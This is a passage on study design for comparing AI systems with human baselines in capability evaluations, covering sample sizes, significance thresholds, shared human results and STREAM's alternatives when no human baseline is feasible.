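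Several baselines can share one AI group. With 100 people per group, a single study with one AI group and two baselines needs 300 people, while two separate studies need 400. Adding a second baseline to a two-group trial increases the sample by half. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims, which would require about 70% more participants than the usual 0.05 for the same chance of detecting an effect. Researchers who can't recruit enough people for both would often learn more from the second baseline, since a stricter threshold is of little use if the baseline doesn't fit the question.

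The mixed baseline also saves money, because once researchers have measured the click rates for generic and specialist emails, they can calculate the baseline for any mixture of the two without another experiment.

Teams could also share human results. The solutions that Paskov and colleagues collected from their interviews include standard tasks and common conventions for baselines and control groups. With these, several later AI studies could reuse one careful study of human performance. However, participants would no longer be randomly assigned to groups, and the people or their tools may have changed between studies. Shared results are most useful when the gap between humans and AI is too large for such changes to explain.

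Sometimes even one human baseline is illegal, unsafe or too expensive. STREAM then asks developers to explain why they have none, if possible with an estimate of the cost, and to provide another point of comparison. For example, a panel of experts can agree in advance which scores would be worrying. Developers can also compare the model with earlier ones, though McCaslin and colleagues warn that gradual changes can go unnoticed, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem.
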